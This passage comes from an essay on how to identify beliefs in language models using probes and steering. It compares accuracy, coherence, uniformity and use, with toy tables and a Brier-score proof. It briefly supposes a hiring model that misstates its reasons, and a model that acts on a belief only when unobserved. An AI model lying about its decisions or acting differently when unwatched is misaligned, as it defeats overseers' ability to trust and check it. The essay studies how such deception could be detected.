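| very large | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

The best probe in this example moves the first feature by only 0.08 per unit of push, compared with 0.95 for the difference of averages.

Real models show a similar pattern. Sadeghi and Becker tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, on two concepts, the truth of answers to TruthfulQA and the sentiment of reviews. They compared pushes that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could have a larger effect just by disrupting the model more. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. Yet for truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for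 the true answer over the best false one only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages did.

Directions closer to the difference of averages steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. But the drop in steering performance from using the best probe varied, and for sentiment the best probes steered about as well as the difference of averages.

These results show that the most accurate truth direction isn't necessarily the best one for changing the model. The same *state* could still be both accurate and used. A probe may use some features only to cancel noise, just as a haulage company may work out the weight of a truck's cargo by weighing the truck and subtracting the weight of its fuel. Draining the tank wouldn't add cargo, even though the calculation uses the fuel's weight. A diagram in Herrmann and Levinstein's paper has one arrow for both reading the model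 and changing it, but their use standard doesn't require the two directions to be the same.

If the directions differ, we need another reason to think that they concern the same state. Raising the probe's score by pushing along the difference of averages isn't enough, because that result is mathematically guaranteed for the λ = 0 direction. A better test would use sentences on which the two readings disagree, which in the invented example are those with a high second feature and a low first one. If the model's answers followed the first feature, the more accurate probe would be reading something the model didn't use.

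In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker found a direction that worked fairly well for both purposes. They asked the models 4,000 trivia questions, and the direction separated questions a model couldn't answer in six attempts from those it could. When the models had been wrong and unsure, pushing towards "unknown" raised the share of questions they declined by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When they had confidently repeated a wrong answer, the increases were only 5, 4 and 2 points. The probe's own direction worked almost as well as the difference of averages in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama.

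We would expect this pattern if the push lowered the models' confidence, since a small loss of confidence matters most when confidence is already low. But the models had declined to answer between 68 and 92% of the questions in the "unknown" group, so the direction might be closer to a tendency to say "I don't know" than to a credence.

Accuracy and use can also favor different candidates when a model is examined at different moments. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studies whether models retract wrong answers they have just given, and finds that they rarely do. A probe's reading just after the wrong answer predicts whether the model will retract it, and steering experiments suggest that the probed state helps cause the retraction. Yet this reading often conflicts with the answer the model gives when asked about the same fact separately. By the use standard, the momentary state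 is the better candidate for the belief behind the retraction, even when the separate answer is more accurate. Fine-tuning that made the momentary state more accurate also made the models better at retracting, as we would expect if that state meets the use standard for belief.

### One direction for every subject

A uniform method can also be less accurate than a specialized one. A probe trained on a single subject can use the general direction if no other works better, so with enough training data it should be at least as accurate on that subject as the general probe.

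How much accuracy a general direction loses depends on how much the subjects have in common. Suppose a model represents truth along a different axis for each subject, and the axes are at right angles to each other. True and false statements are on average 3 units apart along the relevant axis, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A single direction that leans equally towards all the axes then separates true from false statements less well as the number of subjects grows.

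| Subjects | Separation along the shared direction | AUROC | Movement along each axis per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

With two subjects, the shared direction's AUROC is only 5 points lower than that of the specialized directions, but its effect on the model is 29% weaker. So a general direction can score almost as well as specialized ones on an accuracy test but be noticeably less effective at changing the model.

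Ying and colleagues think something like this may explain their results. Their general probe was about as accurate as the best specialized ones, but steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse. They suggest that only the specialized directions combined in the general one affect the output. If so, no direction in their experiment meets all four standards, since the general direction doesn't meet the standard of use and the specialized ones don't meet the standard of uniformity.

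That conclusion depends on whether their intervention tested use in the right way. They added the same vector to the model's activations whichever answer they were scoring. This is more like making someone slightly more inclined to believe *everything*, which would give them no reason to prefer the correct answer, than like changing a particular belief. Adding the vector also had little effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Where the model was most confident in the right one, specialized directions raised the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 11%, and the general direction lowered it by about 10%.

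A direction found from statements about cities did reverse a model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words, which suggests that a general direction can meet the use standard. But the researchers in that experiment asked the model for a verdict on the same statement they altered. A general direction could therefore meet the standard in a true-or-false quiz but fail it when the model answers an ordinary question.

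### Coherence need not cost accuracy

Incoherent credences can always be made coherent without becoming less accurate. For example, credences of 0.66 in *X* and 0.58 in not-*X* add up to 1.24. Subtracting half the excess, 0.12, from each gives 0.54 and 0.46, which have a lower combined Brier penalty whether *X* is true or false. The table shows these totals, along with those for two other coherent pairs.

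| Credences in *X* and not-*X* | Penalty if *X* is true | Penalty if *X* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 and 0.58 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.423 | 0.583 |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.231 | 0.871 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.620 | 0.020 |

The improvement is no accident. Let *e* be half the excess, and let *q* be the distance of each corrected credence from the truth. This distance is the same for both because they add up to 1. The corrected penalty is therefore 2*q*². The original credences were at distances *q* − *e* and *q* + *e*, so their penalty was

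(*q* − *e*)² + (*q* + *e*)² = 2*q*² + 2*e*².

The correction lowers the Brier penalty by 2*e*², or 0.0288 here, whatever the facts are. For any finite set of propositions, the coherent credences nearest to an incoherent set have a lower Brier penalty than that set, again whatever the facts are. James Joyce's 1998 defence of the probability axioms, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite among the arguments for coherence, develops this idea for other measures of accuracy.

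The theorem guarantees only that some coherent credences beat the incoherent ones whether *X* is true or false. Keeping 0.66 for *X* and lowering not-*X* to 0.34 is also coherent, but it does worse than the original if *X* is false. Credences of 0.10 in *X* and 0.90 in not-*X* are coherent too, but they are very inaccurate if *X* is true. A coherent candidate may still be badly wrong, as the probes trained only for coherence were.

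Accuracy and coherence can conflict when beliefs are yes-or-no. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Someone who believes that each ticket will lose, but also that one will win, has inconsistent beliefs, yet 1,000 of their 1,001 beliefs are right. They could make their beliefs consistent by picking one ticket as the winner. All 1,001 would then be right if they picked correctly, but there is a 99.9% chance that only 999 would be. Herrmann and Levinstein say yes-or-no beliefs should be logically consistent "or near enough", which leaves room for cases like this. Credences remove the conflict, because a credence of 0.001 that each ticket will win is both coherent and sensible.

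Correcting credences can, however, put coherence in conflict with use. A researcher could easily replace a probe's credences of 0.66 in *X* and 0.58 in not-*X* with 0.54 and 0.46, but the model might go on acting on the original numbers, in which case the model itself would still be incoherent. Offered a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if *X* is true, it would buy if it acted on 0.66 and refuse if it acted on 0.54. If it buys this ticket and also pays 55 cents for a similar ticket on not-*X*, the corrected credences are more accurate than the originals but worse at explaining what it did.

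### Choosing when no candidate is best on everything

When different candidates do best on different standards, the winner depends on how we combine the standards. Suppose we give three candidates invented scores out of 10 on each standard.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General truth direction | 8 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Specialized truth direction | 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
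| Assistant's stated credence | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Only the assistant's stated credence scores at least 5 on every standard, and no candidate scores at least 6 on all four. The general direction has the highest total, with 27 against 26 for each of the others. If use counts double, the specialized direction has the highest total, with 34 against 33 for the stated credence and 30 for the general direction.

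A minimum threshold for each standard prevents a candidate from making up for complete failure on one by excelling on another. That is attractive because a state that never affects the output is not a belief, however accurate it is. But any precise threshold is arbitrary, and a tiny difference in score can decide whether a state qualifies.

Weighting the four standards avoids sharp cut-offs but requires a common scale. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much AUROC to give up for a 20% stronger steering effect. Even with equal weights, measuring accuracy with the Brier score instead of AUROC could change the ranking of the candidates.

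Herrmann and Levinstein's text partly supports both approaches. They call the standards requirements, which suggests thresholds, but they also let a state meet them to different degrees, which suggests something more like weights. Their point that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone is a good reason not to let an excellent score on one standard make up for a zero on another, but it doesn't establish where the minimums should be.

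On their view, one state is more belief-like than another if it is at least as good on every standard and better on at least one. No candidate in the table beats another in this way, so their text gives no ranking of these candidates.

Uniformity, unlike use, mainly benefits people studying the model. It therefore seems reasonable to require some minimum of use for every purpose, but to accept a non-uniform state if we only want to know what a model believes about one subject, such as medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein don't draw this conclusion, and someone who wants to monitor a model on unfamiliar subjects would have good reason to insist on uniformity.

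We could also choose different candidates for different purposes. Ying and colleagues suggest general directions for monitoring models and specialized ones for changing them. Smolin and Wilder conclude that, at least in settings like theirs, belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. Neither view requires one candidate to be best at everything.

This works less well when a purpose depends on several standards at once. Smolin and Wilder point out that evaluators presuppose beliefs when they define and measure deception. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant and says she is unqualified, while a general probe assigns a credence of 0.9 to "she is qualified". The model appears to be lying, but if its decision came from another state, which assigned that claim 0.3, its statement matched the credence it acted on. To detect lies, we would need a method that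 reads the state behind the decision and also works on new applicants.

Behavioural tests can help show what a decision depended on. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles with graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model says mattered most with the one its choices suggest mattered most. In the hiring case, this comparison could expose a false explanation even if no probe had found the relevant belief. But the company still wouldn't know whether the model had misjudged the candidate's experience or had judged it correctly and given it too little weight.

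### Passing every test without believing

A state might also meet all four standards and still not be a belief. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises the possibility that language models *accept* claims rather than believe them. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A climber who is 98% sure that a rope is sound may still plan as if it will break. Her assumption guides what she does, and she has to keep it roughly consistent with the rest of her plan.

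Friedman and Duede argue that acceptances could pass the usual tests for belief, and that current probes are too coarse to distinguish them from beliefs. Beliefs depend on evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes. For example, a climber who assumes that her rope will break may stop assuming it when she is only a metre above the ground, although she is no more confident in the rope than before.

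Probes could help to close this gap in the four standards. A researcher could give a model the same evidence about a backup file in two prompts, one where losing the data would be trivial and one where it would be disastrous. If the probe's reading for "the backup works" fell when the stakes rose, the state would look like acceptance. If the reading stayed the same and only the model's caution increased, it would look like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for probes would be a research task in itself.

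Some behavioural evidence favours belief over acceptance. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, one hidden credence predicted the strongest models' choices whatever the stakes. An acceptance that shifted with the stakes would have predicted them less well. However, that credence came from the models' replies, so the result doesn't show that any probe detects a belief.

Friedman and Duede also mention theories on which beliefs are fragmented, so that someone believes different things in different contexts. For example, a man may remember his sister's birthday when filling in a form, yet book a holiday on that date because he hasn't connected the two. He has beliefs about the date, but he doesn't act on the same ones in every context. A model could likewise have one state that meets the standards in one kind of task and another that meets them elsewhere.

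It would then be misleading to say that the model has no beliefs just because no state meets the standards in every context. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that attributing beliefs to such a model would be less helpful. They don't say how many partial successes would make it helpful again, or whether several states that each meet the standards in one context count as several beliefs or as a failure to find one.

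Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead, testing models across many environments and using probes to help explain the patterns. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model is fragmented, because a researcher who knows which contexts produce different behaviour knows where to compare activations. But this approach makes it harder to study a belief that hasn't yet affected behaviour, such as one a model acts on only when it thinks nobody is watching.
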